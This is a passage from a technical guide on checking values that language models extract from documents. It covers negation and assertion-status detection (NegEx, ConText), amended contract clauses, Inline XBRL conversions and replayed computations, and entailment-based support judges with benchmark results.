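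Constraints within a record also fail to catch the error when a whole record moves. In the experiments by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 98.6% of the misplaced values they could trace had moved together with every other value in their record. If a model files one customer's entire invoice under another customer, the amounts still add up and the dates are still in order.

The researchers reduced these errors by sorting the input into the order of the output and having the model write each record's full path, such as the school, class and student, instead of nesting the records. With both changes, three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters made no mistakes on the new synthetic tasks or on a set of real protein data. The input can't be sorted this way when the model still has to find the records in a document, but the model can still write the path. For a batch of invoices, it would return the customer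 and invoice number with every amount and include both in its quotations. A program could then compare them with the record where the model put the amount.

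## NegEx, ConText and amended contracts: negated, hypothetical and superseded passages

A genuine quotation about the right field can still give the wrong value. In the services agreement, the word "exclusivity" appears only in a statement that there is none, and clause 7 still shows the notice period that the parties later changed. Researchers working on medical records ran into this problem early, because doctors write down what they have ruled out as well as what they have found. A search for "pneumonia" in hospital notes returns notes about patients who have it, don't have it, might develop it or had a father with it. These passages differ in assertion status, which is whether something is presented as true, false, hypothetical, past or true of someone else.

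### NegEx: phrases that deny a finding

*A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) describes NegEx, a program that decides whether a sentence denies a medical finding. It uses lists of phrases and counts words, without analysing grammar.

1. Other software splits the notes into sentences, removes the punctuation and marks each finding or disease that appears in a medical vocabulary.
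2. NegEx looks for trigger phrases such as "no", "denies" and "no evidence of". It ignores phrases that only look like negations, such as "gram negative", which describes a type of bacteria.
3. If no more than five words separate a trigger from a finding that follows it, NegEx marks the finding as absent. A few triggers, such as "unlikely", apply to findings that come before them.
4. NegEx leaves every other finding unmarked.

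In "The Supplier does not grant exclusivity", one word separates "not" from "exclusivity", so the same rule would correctly mark exclusivity as denied.

The five-word limit is a compromise between catching absent findings and wrongly marking others as absent. An earlier program marked every finding from the trigger to the end of the sentence as absent. On 1,000 test sentences, it caught 88.3% of the absent findings, but only 68.4% of the findings it marked were really absent. NegEx caught 77.8%, and 84.5% of the findings it marked were really absent. It missed findings at the end of long lists, more than five words after the "no".

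A five-word scope can also be too long. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", only four words separate "denies" from "dizziness", so "dizziness" falls within the scope. Later versions of NegEx therefore use terminators, words such as "but" and "however" that end a trigger's scope. Terminators don't solve every case. The 2001 version wrongly negated the edema in "no cyanosis and positive edema", but making "and" a terminator would break lists in which "no" applies to every item.

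The word "not" was a less reliable trigger than most. Only 58% of the findings that NegEx marked as negated because of it were actually absent. "We did not detect an infection" and "We did not treat the infection" have the same structure, but the patient has an infection only in the second. Similarly, a contract might provide that the supplier "shall not withdraw exclusivity", and a rule based on distance would mark exclusivity as negated.

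### ConText: time, conditions and other people

*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to cover when a finding occurred and whom it concerns. By default, ConText treats each finding as affirmed, recent and the patient's own. A trigger changes one of these defaults for every finding in its scope, which usually runs to the end of the sentence unless a terminator comes first. The table shows the results for 1,620 findings in 90 emergency department reports.

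| Status | Some triggers | Example | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negated | no, denies | "No fever" | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| hypothetical | if, return | the patient should return if she develops fever | 82.5% | 94.3% |
| historical | history, previous | a history of lung disease | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| someone else's | father, mother | the patient's father has heart failure | 50.0% | 100% |

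The last row is based on only eight findings, of which ConText detected four. ConText's negation scores are much higher than NegEx's, but the tests aren't comparable, because ConText's covered only 55 conditions and other software had already handled some of the negations.

Each status has its own terminators. For example, "presenting" ends the scope of "history", because the doctor has moved on to the current visit. A terminator can also end a scope too early. In one report, the patient was to return if she had chest discomfort "which was discussed with her", shortness of breath or swelling. The word "her" is a terminator for hypotheticals, so ConText recorded the shortness of breath as a current symptom.

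Contracts contain similar passages. "Either party may terminate this Agreement" describes a possible termination, so it doesn't support a value of true in a field called `terminated`. A fee that applies "if the Customer orders more than 10,000 units" isn't the ordinary fee. An introductory paragraph may describe an earlier agreement, perhaps between other companies, whose terms don't belong in the record.

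### Assertion status in 2010 and today

Uzuner, South and colleagues (2011), in *2010 i2b2/VA challenge on concepts, assertions, and relations in clinical text*, describe a competition with a task on assertion status. The organisers marked medical problems in hospital notes, and each team's system sorted every problem into one of six categories. Kim, Riloff and Meystre (2011), in *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes*, list how common each category was and how well the best entry did. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, tested newer models on the same competition's data. The last three columns give scores out of 100.

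| Category | Example | Share of test cases | Best entry, 2010 | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | the patient's oxygen level dropped overnight | 70.2% | 95.9 | 93.7 | 97.6 |
| absent | no evidence of diarrhoea | 19.5% | 94.2 | 89.1 | 97.5 |
| possible | a stroke, probably caused by a clot | 4.8% | 64.3 | 69.2 | 75.9 |
| hypothetical | tablets to take if pain occurs | 3.9% | 88.4 | 67.7 | 91.1 |
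| conditional | short of breath when climbing stairs | 0.9% | 26.3 | not scored separately | not scored separately |
| someone else's | a mother's heart attack | 0.8% | 82.4 | 80.5 | 94.3 |

The best entry in 2010 scored 93.6 overall but did poorly on the "possible" and "conditional" categories. Nearly 90% of the problems were either present or absent, so errors in the rare categories barely affected the overall score. A developer should therefore measure each category separately.

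The GPT-4o results are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4o is old, and Kocaman and colleagues disguised the medical terms before sending it the notes, which may have lowered its scores. They also work for John Snow Labs, which makes the fine-tuned model, and they trained that model on examples from the same dataset. NegEx scored 89.7 on absent problems, slightly above GPT-4o, but the team could test it on only about three quarters of those problems.

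Newer models do well on negation. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed three of them ten examples, then asked them to remove denied findings from radiology reports. The team checked whether each model had correctly removed or kept 12 alert words, such as "fracture". GPT-5.3 Chat had an F1 score of 97.4%, Gemma 4 had 95.7% and Qwen3.6-Plus had 95.0%. Small BERT-type models reached 98.2% to 98.5% after training on 4,200 human-labelled reports.

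Gemma 4 caught 97.4% of the denials in ordinary sentences but only 81.5% of those in symbols or shorthand, such as "(–) Metastasis". GPT-5.3 Chat caught 97.2% of the shorthand ones. Accuracy on shorthand matters for business forms, which often have entries such as "Exclusivity: No". The test contained no alert words negated by a prefix, as in "nontumoral", so it doesn't show how the models would handle "non-exclusive".

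The sentence containing a finding doesn't always identify the person concerned. Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues, in *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, analyse the errors of one system entered in the 2010 competition. It correctly assigned 113 problems to someone other than the patient, 104 of them under a "Family History" heading. Elsewhere in the notes it found only nine and recorded 24 others as the patient's own. A checker should therefore use the section heading as well as the sentence.

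A passage can also have more than one status. One note reported no strokes in other family members, which is both a negation and a statement about people other than the patient. The competition's rules gave priority to "someone else's", but Clark and colleagues' system labeled all eight such cases "absent". ConText avoids the conflict by recording negation separately from whom the statement is about, which is also the better design for a field checker.

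### "No" and "not documented"

Medical schemas have long distinguished between explicitly denying something and not mentioning it, as the `exclusivity` field does with false and null. According to *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus*, a 2008 competition on obesity had separate categories for "absent" and "unmentioned".

Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, tested how consistently current models make the distinction. The schema had 17 questions about hospital discharge summaries, such as whether the doctors had referred the patient for cardiac rehabilitation, and the model could answer each with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Murin wrote three prompts for the schema: one in ordinary prose, one that asked for quotations first, and one in the form of a questionnaire. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano ran all three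 on the same 1,500 summaries.

Murin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. Across a bigger set of 6,500 summaries, the disagreements divided as follows:

| The prompts disagreed between | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| "no" and "not documented" | 68.6% |
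| "yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "yes" and "no" | 1.9% |

Different prompts rarely led to opposite answers, but when the document didn't mention something, one prompt often led to "no" and another to "not documented". When Murin merged these two answers into one, kappa rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the rise isn't just a result of having fewer options. But Murin relabelled the existing answers rather than rerunning the models with a two-way schema, which might produce different answers.

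Changing the model affected the answers more than changing the prompt did. With the same prompt, the small and large models agreed on the three-way answers with a median kappa of only 0.32 to 0.43, which rose to about 0.7 when "no" and "not documented" were merged. A developer who switches models may therefore find that many values have changed from "no" to "not documented", or the reverse, for the same documents.

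The wording of a prompt can still make a large difference. Before the main comparison, the questionnaire systematically disagreed with the other two prompts on several questions. Murin had a model rewrite the questionnaire to fix these patterns, and the targeted disagreements fell from 547 to 75.

These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody labelled the summaries by hand and three prompts can produce the same wrong answer. But when they disagree about whether a summary denies something or doesn't mention it, at least one must be wrong. Murin suggests merging the two answers if users don't need the difference, or asking about documentation in a separate field. A grounding check can also accept "no" only with a quotation that denies the fact, because a model that answers "no" after finding nothing will have no such quotation.

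### Checking the sentence around a quotation

Suppose a model returns true for `exclusivity` and quotes "grant exclusivity". The quotation is verbatim and its offsets are correct, but it leaves out "not". A program can use the offsets to recover the whole sentence, "The Supplier does not grant exclusivity", and then search it for triggers. This takes almost no computation and catches the error.

Checking the surrounding sentence usually works for negation because the relevant words tend to be close. In the 2010 competition data, Kocaman and colleagues found 95% of these words within nine tokens before the medical problem or 15 after it. Their fine-tuned model did worse with the whole document than with two sentences on either side of the problem.

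A trigger should only flag a sentence for a closer check, because the sentence may still support the extracted value. For example, "The Supplier shall not supply any other food company" contains "not", yet it grants a form of exclusivity. A support judge can check the flagged sentences. A false alarm then adds one call to the judge, and sentences without a trigger need no call for this purpose. The trigger list should include words such as "if", "unless", "may" and "previously", as well as prefixes such as "non-".

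### Passages that a later text replaces

The notice period is harder to check because the amendment changed it from 90 to 60. If a model returns 90 and quotes "ninety (90)" from clause 7, the characters match and the offsets are correct. A label check also passes, because the clause concerns termination. The sentence affirms the period and contains no "not" or "if", and a support judge given only clause 7 will approve the value.

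In this short agreement the amendment comes immediately after clause 7, so a judge given two sentences on either side of the clause would also be given the amendment. In a real contract the amendment might be 80 pages later or in a separate file, so no fixed amount of surrounding text is sure to include it. A check that repeats the extraction on the cited clause alone would return 90 again.

Other documents have superseded passages too, and each kind needs a different rule.

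| Kind of document | How the old value survives | Why it is hard to spot |
|---|---|---|
| amended contract | the original clause stays in the file | the amendment may not mention the subject of the clause |
| restated accounts | last year's report keeps the original revenue figure | both figures may be right, one as first reported and one as restated |
| corrected laboratory report | the first report stays in the patient's record | the two reports may look almost the same |
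| copied medical note | a doctor copies an old note into today's | the newest note contains old information |

The program has to determine what a later text changes, because the most recent text doesn't always supersede earlier text. If a doctor writes "second day of antibiotics" on Tuesday and copies the line into Friday's note, the latest document contains a statement that was already out of date when the doctor saved the note. An amendment can also have a later date than a clause without affecting that clause.

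The medical systems dealt with a limited version of this problem. In one of NegEx's test sentences, a patient was under precautions for neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells, and two days later was "no longer neutropenic". NegEx treated the two mentions as one. The system built around ConText had a separate module that resolved contradictions across a report. Its final classifications agreed well with a physician's (kappa 0.85), even though ConText's mistakes caused 22 of its 51 errors. The researchers suggest that repetition in the reports limited the effect of these mistakes. Repetition helps less in contracts, because an amendment may appear only once while the old term appears in several places.

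### Searching for overriding text

A checker can look for an override by starting from the quoted passage and searching for anything that refers to it.

1. **List the references.** For clause 7, these include "clause 7", the quoted words "ninety (90)", the subject ("notice", "terminate") and the name of the agreement.
2. **Search everything.** The program looks for the references and for words that signal a change, such as "amend", "replace", "delete", "restated", "corrected" and "notwithstanding". It searches the whole document and any attached amendments.
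3. **Read the matches.** A model sees each match beside the original passage and answers whether it changes the passage, how, and from what date.
4. **Apply the changes in order.** The program substitutes "sixty (60)" for "ninety (90)", which gives "Either party may terminate this Agreement on sixty (60) days' notice".
5. **Search again.** A second amendment might change "sixty (60)" to "thirty (30)", or cancel Amendment No. 1 without naming clause 7. The program repeats the search for each change it finds.

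The model then extracts the value from the updated clause, and the record keeps pointers to both clause 7 and the amendment.

Which amendments a program finds depends on the references it searches for. A search for "notice" finds only clause 7, because the amendment mentions neither notice nor termination. Searches for "clause 7" and "ninety (90)" each find both passages. If another amendment said "The notice period is now sixty days", only the search for "notice" would find it. A complete restatement of the agreement might mention none of the old wording, so a program should also look for titles such as "Amended and Restated Agreement".

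The schema also needs a date, because the correct notice period changes over time and an amendment can take effect after the parties sign it. A `notice_days` field should specify the date it applies to, such as the date of extraction. Financial fields should similarly specify whether to use the original or the restated figure.

Searching for words takes little compute, but having a model read the document can take a lot. If a contract has 50,000 words and the record has 40 fields, giving a judge the whole contract separately for each field means processing 2 million words. Having a model read the contract once and list every passage that changes another takes much less. If it finds ten changes of 60 words each, comparing all 40 fields with the list adds 24,000 words, for a total of 74,000. However, one missed amendment can then affect several fields, so the program should still run the word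 searches for important values.

A value may be out of date even if the program finds no override, because the amendment may use unexpected wording or be in a file the program never received. If the developer supplied only the original contract, 90 is the grounded value even though it is no longer the notice period. The record should therefore list the files the program searched, so that a reviewer can notice a missing amendment.

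A developer can estimate how often the search fails by adding amendments to contracts whose terms are known and measuring what share of each style the checker misses. Some amendments should name the clause, some should name only the subject, and some should replace a whole section. The developer should also add amendments that mention the clause without changing the extracted value, such as one that alters the address for notices, to measure how often the checker wrongly rejects a term that is still in force.

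## Inline XBRL: checking normalized and computed values

Even when a program has the right passage, the value may not be printed there, as with the date and both fees in the record of the services agreement. The program can check such a value by repeating the conversion from the printed text, if it knows which conversion was used.

Company reporting has a well-developed version of this method. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a standard for machine-readable financial data, and Inline XBRL puts that data inside the web page that people read. Each machine-readable number comes from a printed figure wrapped in a tag, whose attributes specify how a program should convert the figure.

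According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's page *Inline XBRL*, US companies must use the format for the cover page and financial statements in their annual and quarterly reports. The Council of the European Union describes a similar duty for consolidated statements that follow international accounting standards. The current specification is a July 2026 edit of version 1.1, and XBRL International calls the changes minor in *Inline XBRL 1.1 update goes live* (2026).

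### How a printed figure becomes a number

Suppose a company's results table has the heading "£ million" and the profit row reads "(1,234)". The brackets mean a loss. The tagged figure could look like this:

```
(<ix:nonFraction name="ex:ProfitLoss" contextRef="year2025" unitRef="GBP"
   format="ixt:num-dot-decimal" scale="6" sign="-"
   decimals="-6">1,234</ix:nonFraction>)
```

| Attribute | Value here | What it declares |
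|---|---|---|
| name | ex:ProfitLoss | the item, chosen from a published list called a taxonomy |
| contextRef | year2025 | the company and period, defined elsewhere in the file |
| unitRef | GBP | the unit, also defined elsewhere in the file |
| format | num-dot-decimal | commas group the digits and a dot marks the decimals |
| scale | 6 | multiply by 10 to the power of 6 |
| sign | - | make the number negative |
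| decimals | -6 | the figure is accurate to the nearest million |

XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Part 1* (2013) sets out the order of the conversion.

1. The program applies the format rule to "1,234" and gets 1234.
2. It multiplies by 10⁶ and gets 1,234,000,000.
3. It changes the sign and gets −1,234,000,000.

The brackets stay outside the tag. No format rule may change a number's sign, according to XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Part 0* (2026), so a minus can come only from the `sign` attribute. The `decimals` attribute doesn't change the value, but indicates that the company may have rounded it from any loss between £1,233.5 million and £1,234.5 million.

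The program computes −1,234,000,000 from the text on the page. The file doesn't store that value separately, so correcting the printed figure also corrects the data. Before Inline XBRL, US companies prepared the readable report and then tagged a separate copy of the data, and the two could differ.

The format rules come from a fixed list. XBRL International's draft *Transformation Registry 6* (2024) has 103 rules, most with a pattern that the text must match. One rule turns "3 March 2025" into 2025-03-03 and rejects "30 February 2009". The tag has to name its rule because the same text can match several. For example, "1,234" also matches the rule for decimal commas, which turns it into 1.234.

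### Wrong declarations that replay perfectly

The program takes the attributes as given. If the company declares a scale of 3, the same text becomes −1,234,000 without raising an error. The heading "£ million" shows that the scale should be 6, but it is ordinary page text and the conversion doesn't use it. Dates in column headings are normally untagged too, so a company can also attach this year's period to last year's figure. XBRL International's *SEC staff flag dating woes* reports that some companies gave a calendar year-end even though their financial year ended on another date.

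SEC staff described a scale error in *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019). A company's public float, the value of the shares held by outside investors, was $800 million in the readable report and $8 billion in the data. The SEC doesn't give the cause, but a `scale` that is one too high would have this effect.

Older counts suggest such errors were common. *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors* reports wrong signs in about half of filings and wrong scales in 8% to 12%. But Compliance Week quotes a co-founder of Calcbench, a financial data company, as saying in 2015 that scale errors were the most common problem, so it's uncertain which error was more common. Both counts date from when companies tagged a separate copy. Inline XBRL should have removed copying errors, but it can't remove errors that come from a wrong declaration.

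XBRL US, the standard's American organisation, describes a common sign error in which companies enter a negative number where the data should have a positive one. The mistake is easy to make because brackets mean a loss in a profit row, but in a cost row they often only mean that the number is subtracted. The taxonomy already defines cost of sales as an amount subtracted from revenue, so a printed cost of "(1,234)" should normally be positive in the data. A program that turned every pair of brackets into a minus would give most bracketed costs the wrong sign.

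Simple rules for each item catch many of these errors. A committee set up by XBRL US wrote rules that check for wrong negative values and wrong dates. CFA Institute's *SEC Filers' Errors in XBRL Format Dropped 64%* (2016) attributes the drop to the first set of rules. However, the institute belongs to the committee, and the figure probably covers only errors that the rules can detect. A developer can write the same kind of rule for extraction, such as one requiring that `annual_fee` not be negative.

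### Checking figures against each other

A taxonomy can also define how items add up, such as gross profit = revenue − cost of sales. Suppose revenue is 3,000, the cost of sales is printed as "(1,234)" and gross profit is 1,766. If the company wrongly tags the cost as −1,234, the software calculates gross profit as 3,000 − (−1,234) = 4,234 and reports an inconsistency.

Rounding complicates these checks. In XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* (2022), a company has debtors of €12.1 million, cash of €45.4 million and current assets of €57.6 million. The first two add up to 57.5, although the company rounded all three figures correctly. The older check would report an error. The newer one, Calculations 1.1, treats each figure as a range:

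| Figure, in € million | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| debtors | 12.05 | 12.15 |
| cash | 45.35 | 45.45 |
| debtors plus cash | 57.40 | 57.60 |
| current assets, as reported | 57.55 | 57.65 |

The last two ranges overlap, so the figures pass. This tolerance grows with the number of items. If a company rounds n items and their total to the same unit, the sum can differ from the total by up to (n + 1)/2 units and still pass. For a column of 20 items, that is 10.5 units, so the check can miss a small misread figure.

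The older check also skipped a calculation if any of its figures appeared twice in the report. Calculations 1.1 uses the most precise copy and reports an error if the copies conflict. But it can't compare one year with another, and it may wrongly report an inconsistency if the report contains only some of the items in a sum. XBRL International therefore advises regulators not to require that reports have no inconsistencies. The European regulator proposed adopting the new check in 2025, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on draft RTS amending the taxonomy* (2025).

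Checking that a table adds up cannot detect an error that affects every figure alike. If someone reads "£ million" as thousands, every value is too small by a factor of 1,000, but the totals still match. They also match if the whole table is given the wrong currency or year. These errors are likely whenever a person or a model reads one heading and applies it to every row. To catch them, a program has to compare the table with a figure from outside it, such as revenue in the report's introduction or in last year's accounts.

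### Replaying an extracted value

In document extraction, the model can choose the tags. For each field, it returns the cited spans and the name of an operation, and ordinary code applies that operation to the spans to produce the value.

| Field | Cited text | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| effective_date | "3 March 2025" | parse a date written as day, month name, year | 2025-03-03 |
| annual_fee | "£48,000" | parse an amount in which commas group the digits | 48000, in pounds |
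| monthly_fee | "£48,000" and "twelve equal monthly instalments" | divide the annual fee by the number of instalments | 48,000 / 12 = 4,000 |

The code first confirms that each quotation is in the document, then parses the quoted text and runs the operation. The model must not supply the parsed numbers itself, because they could be wrong even when the quotation is exact, as LangExtract's attributes can be. The parser needs a small table of number words to read "twelve".

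The record should store the computed result, but asking the model for its own value is still useful. If the model returns 4200 and the code gets 4000, the model has miscalculated or named the wrong operation, and the system can retry the field or send it to a reviewer. If the two agree, applying the named operation to the cited text does give that value, but the program still has to check that the cited text is the right text for the field.

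### Dates, currencies, rounding and units

The date 03/04/2025 is 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. The XBRL registry has a separate rule for each order, and both rules accept the date. In an ordinary year, 132 of the 365 days can be misread this way, because the day and the month are different numbers and neither is above 12. The model shouldn't choose the order separately for each date. The program can determine the order once per document by looking for a date that works in only one order, such as 25/04/2025, or for the same date written out in words. If it finds neither, a person should decide.

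Two-digit years also need a rule. The registry places them all between 2000 and 2099, which may suit current company reports but would put a patient's date of birth of 01/06/98 in 2098.

A relative date has to be calculated. If a contract starts "thirty days after signing" and the parties sign on 3 March 2025, the start date is 2 April 2025. "One month after 31 January" requires a convention, since February has no 31st. "Ten working days" requires a list of public holidays, which the contract won't contain, so the record should name the calendar the program used.

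Inline XBRL's conversion doesn't compare a currency symbol with the declared unit. The registry's rule for a number such as "48,000" doesn't accept a pound sign, so the sign stays outside the tag. An extraction system should parse the symbol together with the amount. If a dollar sign could mean US, Canadian or Australian dollars, the model should cite the sentence that names the currency. Converting pounds to euros would require an exchange rate from outside the document, so it is safer to extract the original amount and convert it later.

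Rounding matters when a division isn't exact. An annual fee of £50,000 gives a monthly fee of £4,166.67, and twelve of those make £50,000.04. The operation has to specify the number of decimal places, and any check that multiplies the monthly fee by twelve has to allow for the difference. If the contract states a monthly fee, the program should use that figure and keep the division as a check.

When a table gives the unit in its heading, the model should cite the heading. For the loss of "(1,234)", it would cite the cell and the words "£ million", which the code would convert into a scale of 10⁶ and a unit of pounds. Because the code sets the scale, the model can't wrongly declare a scale of 3. It can still cite the heading of another table, or overlook a row with its own unit, such as "earnings per share (pence)". The code should therefore also require the model to cite the row label, and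 let a unit in the label override the one in the heading.

### Formulas that reach a wrong number

A model that is allowed to write any formula can justify almost any number. Suppose it wrongly chooses a monthly fee of 4,200. It could cite "sixty (60)", "10 January 2026" and "Clause 7" and return 60 × 10 × 7. All three numbers are in the agreement and the arithmetic is correct. The agreement contains only ten different numbers, but adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two of them can give up to 270 results. With three numbers there are nearly 13,000 formulas. This can happen without deception, because the model may choose a value first and then look for a formula because the prompt requires one.

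| Loophole | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| arbitrary formula | 60 × 10 × 7 = 4,200 | a short list of permitted operations for each field |
| real number in the wrong role | a set-up fee of £24,000, divided by 12 | a support check on every operand |
| constant with no source | 48,000 / 10 = 4,800 | a cited span for every number, apart from constants built into the operation |
| operation that ignores its text | "does not grant exclusivity" becomes true | treat the value as an inference |

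For `monthly_fee`, the list could have one entry for copying a printed monthly fee and another for dividing the annual fee by the number of monthly instalments. The model should also be able to return "neither applies". Otherwise it may apply the wrong formula to an unusual contract, such as one with a lower fee in the first three months.

The list alone doesn't prevent the right operation from using the wrong numbers. Each operand has a role, so the program can treat it as a field and check it like any other. For example, it can check whether £48,000 is the annual fee or a deposit, whether twelve is the number of instalments, and whether an amendment has changed either one. The same check applies to figures from a table, which may come from the wrong row.

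If the program has already checked `annual_fee`, the division that gives the monthly fee can use that field instead of citing the text again. This saves a check and keeps the two fields consistent. But if the annual fee is wrong, the monthly fee will be wrong too, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

Inline XBRL allows numbers with no visible source, because a file can have a hidden section. The section has legitimate uses, such as when one printed number belongs under several items. XBRL International warns in its 2026 primer that companies could also use the section to conceal data, and it expects software to check for this. The SEC's filing system does some of this checking. Certent's *Hidden Fact Eligible For Transform EDGAR Warning* shows a warning about four hidden facts that the filer could have attached to visible text.

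An extraction system can be stricter and reject any number without a span unless the number is part of the operation itself, such as the 100 used to convert a percentage. Even 12 isn't a safe constant for calculating the monthly fee, since a contract could spread an annual fee over ten monthly instalments, so the model should have to cite the number of instalments.

Some of the registry's rules return the same value for any text, so rerunning them doesn't check that value against the source. `fixed-true` always returns true, so that a company can attach a yes-or-no item to a standard sentence in its report. It returns true even for "does not grant exclusivity". `fixed-zero` is meant for dashes in tables, but it would also turn "48,000" into 0.

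### Values that need outside knowledge

A computation gives the same result to anyone who runs the named operation on the cited text. An inference also depends on knowledge or judgment from outside that text. Getting a country from a city or a category from a description is an inference. Some values, such as the film trilogy's total running time, involve both.

A lookup table can serve as a second source for facts such as which country a city is in. The record cites the city in the document and the row and version of the table, so a program can repeat the lookup. If the city is "London", the table should return both the United Kingdom and Canada, because there is also a London in Ontario. The program then has to use another part of the address, such as a postcode, or leave the field for a reviewer. Any error in the table will also make the record wrong.

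No table can list every way to describe a service. If a contract covers "monthly removal of kitchen grease" and the schema asks for a category, a support judge can read the description along with a written definition of each category. The judge should also check the `exclusivity` field.

An option that takes less work is to keep the inferred value, cite the text it is based on and mark it as "inferred". People who use the record can then exclude such values or check them first. The mark doesn't make the value more likely to be right, so this option suits fields where a mistake would do little harm, such as a category used only for searching.

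Choosing the item name for an Inline XBRL tag is also an inference, and a difficult one for language models. *XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing fine-tuned models have trouble distinguishing highly similar tags. In the paper's own system, a fine-tuned FLAN-T5-Large describes the tag that a figure needs, a search finds the closest tags in the taxonomy, and ChatGPT-3.5 picks one of them. Both models are several years old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

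Replaying the conversion won't expose a wrong tag, because "1,234" becomes the same number under either tag. Calculation checks sometimes catch the mistake. For example, if a model tags a long-term debt as short-term, the short-term debts will no longer add up to their printed total. But if the wrong tag and the right one belong to the same total, the sum stays correct, and someone has to compare the tag's definition with the row label.

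## EviSearch: a second model reads the cited page

A program can recompute a monthly fee, but it takes a support judge to decide that "does not grant exclusivity" makes the value false. The judge can also catch values that belong to another field, as VERGE's validity check did with medical notes.

### Turning a field into a sentence

A judge needs a full sentence to test, so developers usually write a template that turns the field into a sentence such as "The notice period is 60 days". An entailment model then estimates how likely it is that the source implies the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. *Label Verbalization and Entailment for Effective Zero- and Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (2021) describes this method for finding the relation between two names. *ZS4IE* (2022) applies it to events as well. Both systems use templates to produce a sentence for each possible label, then pick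 the label whose sentence the text most likely implies.

A grounding check tests a value that another model has already chosen. That value may only be the best of several unsupported answers, so the check needs a minimum probability for accepting it. A general language model can do this check if the prompt gives it the source, the sentence and the three possible verdicts.

Small changes in the sentence can change the right verdict, as these examples from the services agreement show.

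| Value | Poor sentence | Problem | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| supplier: Northgate Labs Ltd | "Northgate Labs Ltd is a party to the agreement" | also true of the customer | "Northgate Labs Ltd is the Supplier" |
| monthly_fee: 4000 | "The agreement states a monthly fee of £4,000" | false, since the agreement states only the annual fee | "The Customer pays £4,000 a month" |
| notice_days: 60 | "The notice period is 60 days" | doesn't give the date or say what the notice is for | "On 1 February 2026, either party may terminate the agreement on 60 days' notice" |
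| exclusivity: false | "There is no exclusivity" | seems true of a contract that never mentions it | "The agreement denies exclusivity" |

The 2021 system had trouble with ambiguous templates too. For example, "She was born in" can introduce a city or a year, so the system also checks whether the two items are the right type for the relation.

### How much the judge reads

A judge can correctly approve "60 days" only if it sees both clause 7 and the amendment. Without both, it can read the text it has accurately and still reach the wrong verdict.

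Longer texts cause a different problem, because the judge has to find the relevant passage. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,738 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. GPT-5.1 scored 0.770, where 1 is perfect, when given only the passage that settled each claim, 0.701 with a longer stretch of the page, and 0.700 with extracts from up to ten pages. Llama-3.1-Swallow, a much smaller model, scored 0.691, 0.569 and 0.458 under the same conditions. But human annotators had chosen the short passages. An extractor may quote the wrong passage, and a judge that reads only that quotation can't find the right one.

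Some extra text makes a judge less accurate even when it is short. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the complete answer that the claim came from, the share of claims that LLM-jp-4 judged supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though the prompt told it to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to. All four small open models got worse, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less. A developer using a small judge should probably not show it the rest of the extracted record or the extractor's reasoning.

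### How accurate current judges are

LLM-AggreFact is the standard test of how well a judge can tell whether a document supports a claim. It contains 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.5% for their own product, which combines three models. The best single model on the public leaderboard also scores 79.5%.

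Judges with similar scores can make different mistakes. GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of supported claims and rejects 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its three models, used alone, accepts 89.1% but rejects only 66.6%. That model also did worse on long documents, scoring 80.2% on those under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 or more.

Scores on contracts are similar. The ContractNLI dataset pairs 123 test contracts with 17 fixed sentences, and the judge decides whether the contract implies, contradicts or doesn't mention each one. The ten models tested in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), including GPT-6 Astra, scored between 74.2% and 83.2%. Training on the task still helps. In *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), the best of ten open models without such training reached 81.2%, 5.7% below a BERT-based entailment model trained on ContractNLI.

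These scores understate how well the models would check extracted values, because confusing "contradicts" with "doesn't mention" counts as an error even though either verdict would reject the value. Jev, a model built for answering closed questions, gave the same wrong answer all twelve times for 17 of 93 sentences. In 13 of those cases, the contract didn't mention the subject. Jev answered "contradicts" for eight of them, which would still reject the value, and "implies" for the other five, which would let an unsupported value through. Confusing "contradicts" with "doesn't mention" does matter for a field such as `exclusivity`, which has to distinguish false from null.

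Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote helps little, and it can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three answers from each of four models on those 93 sentences, and accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points.

### Pages on the right topic that don't support the claim

A model judge can mistake a relevant page for one that supports the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested this by changing either the case or only the page number in real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, then asking 14 model configurations whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the citations to the wrong case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Some of the new pages may have supported the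 claim by chance, so the true detection rates could be somewhat higher.

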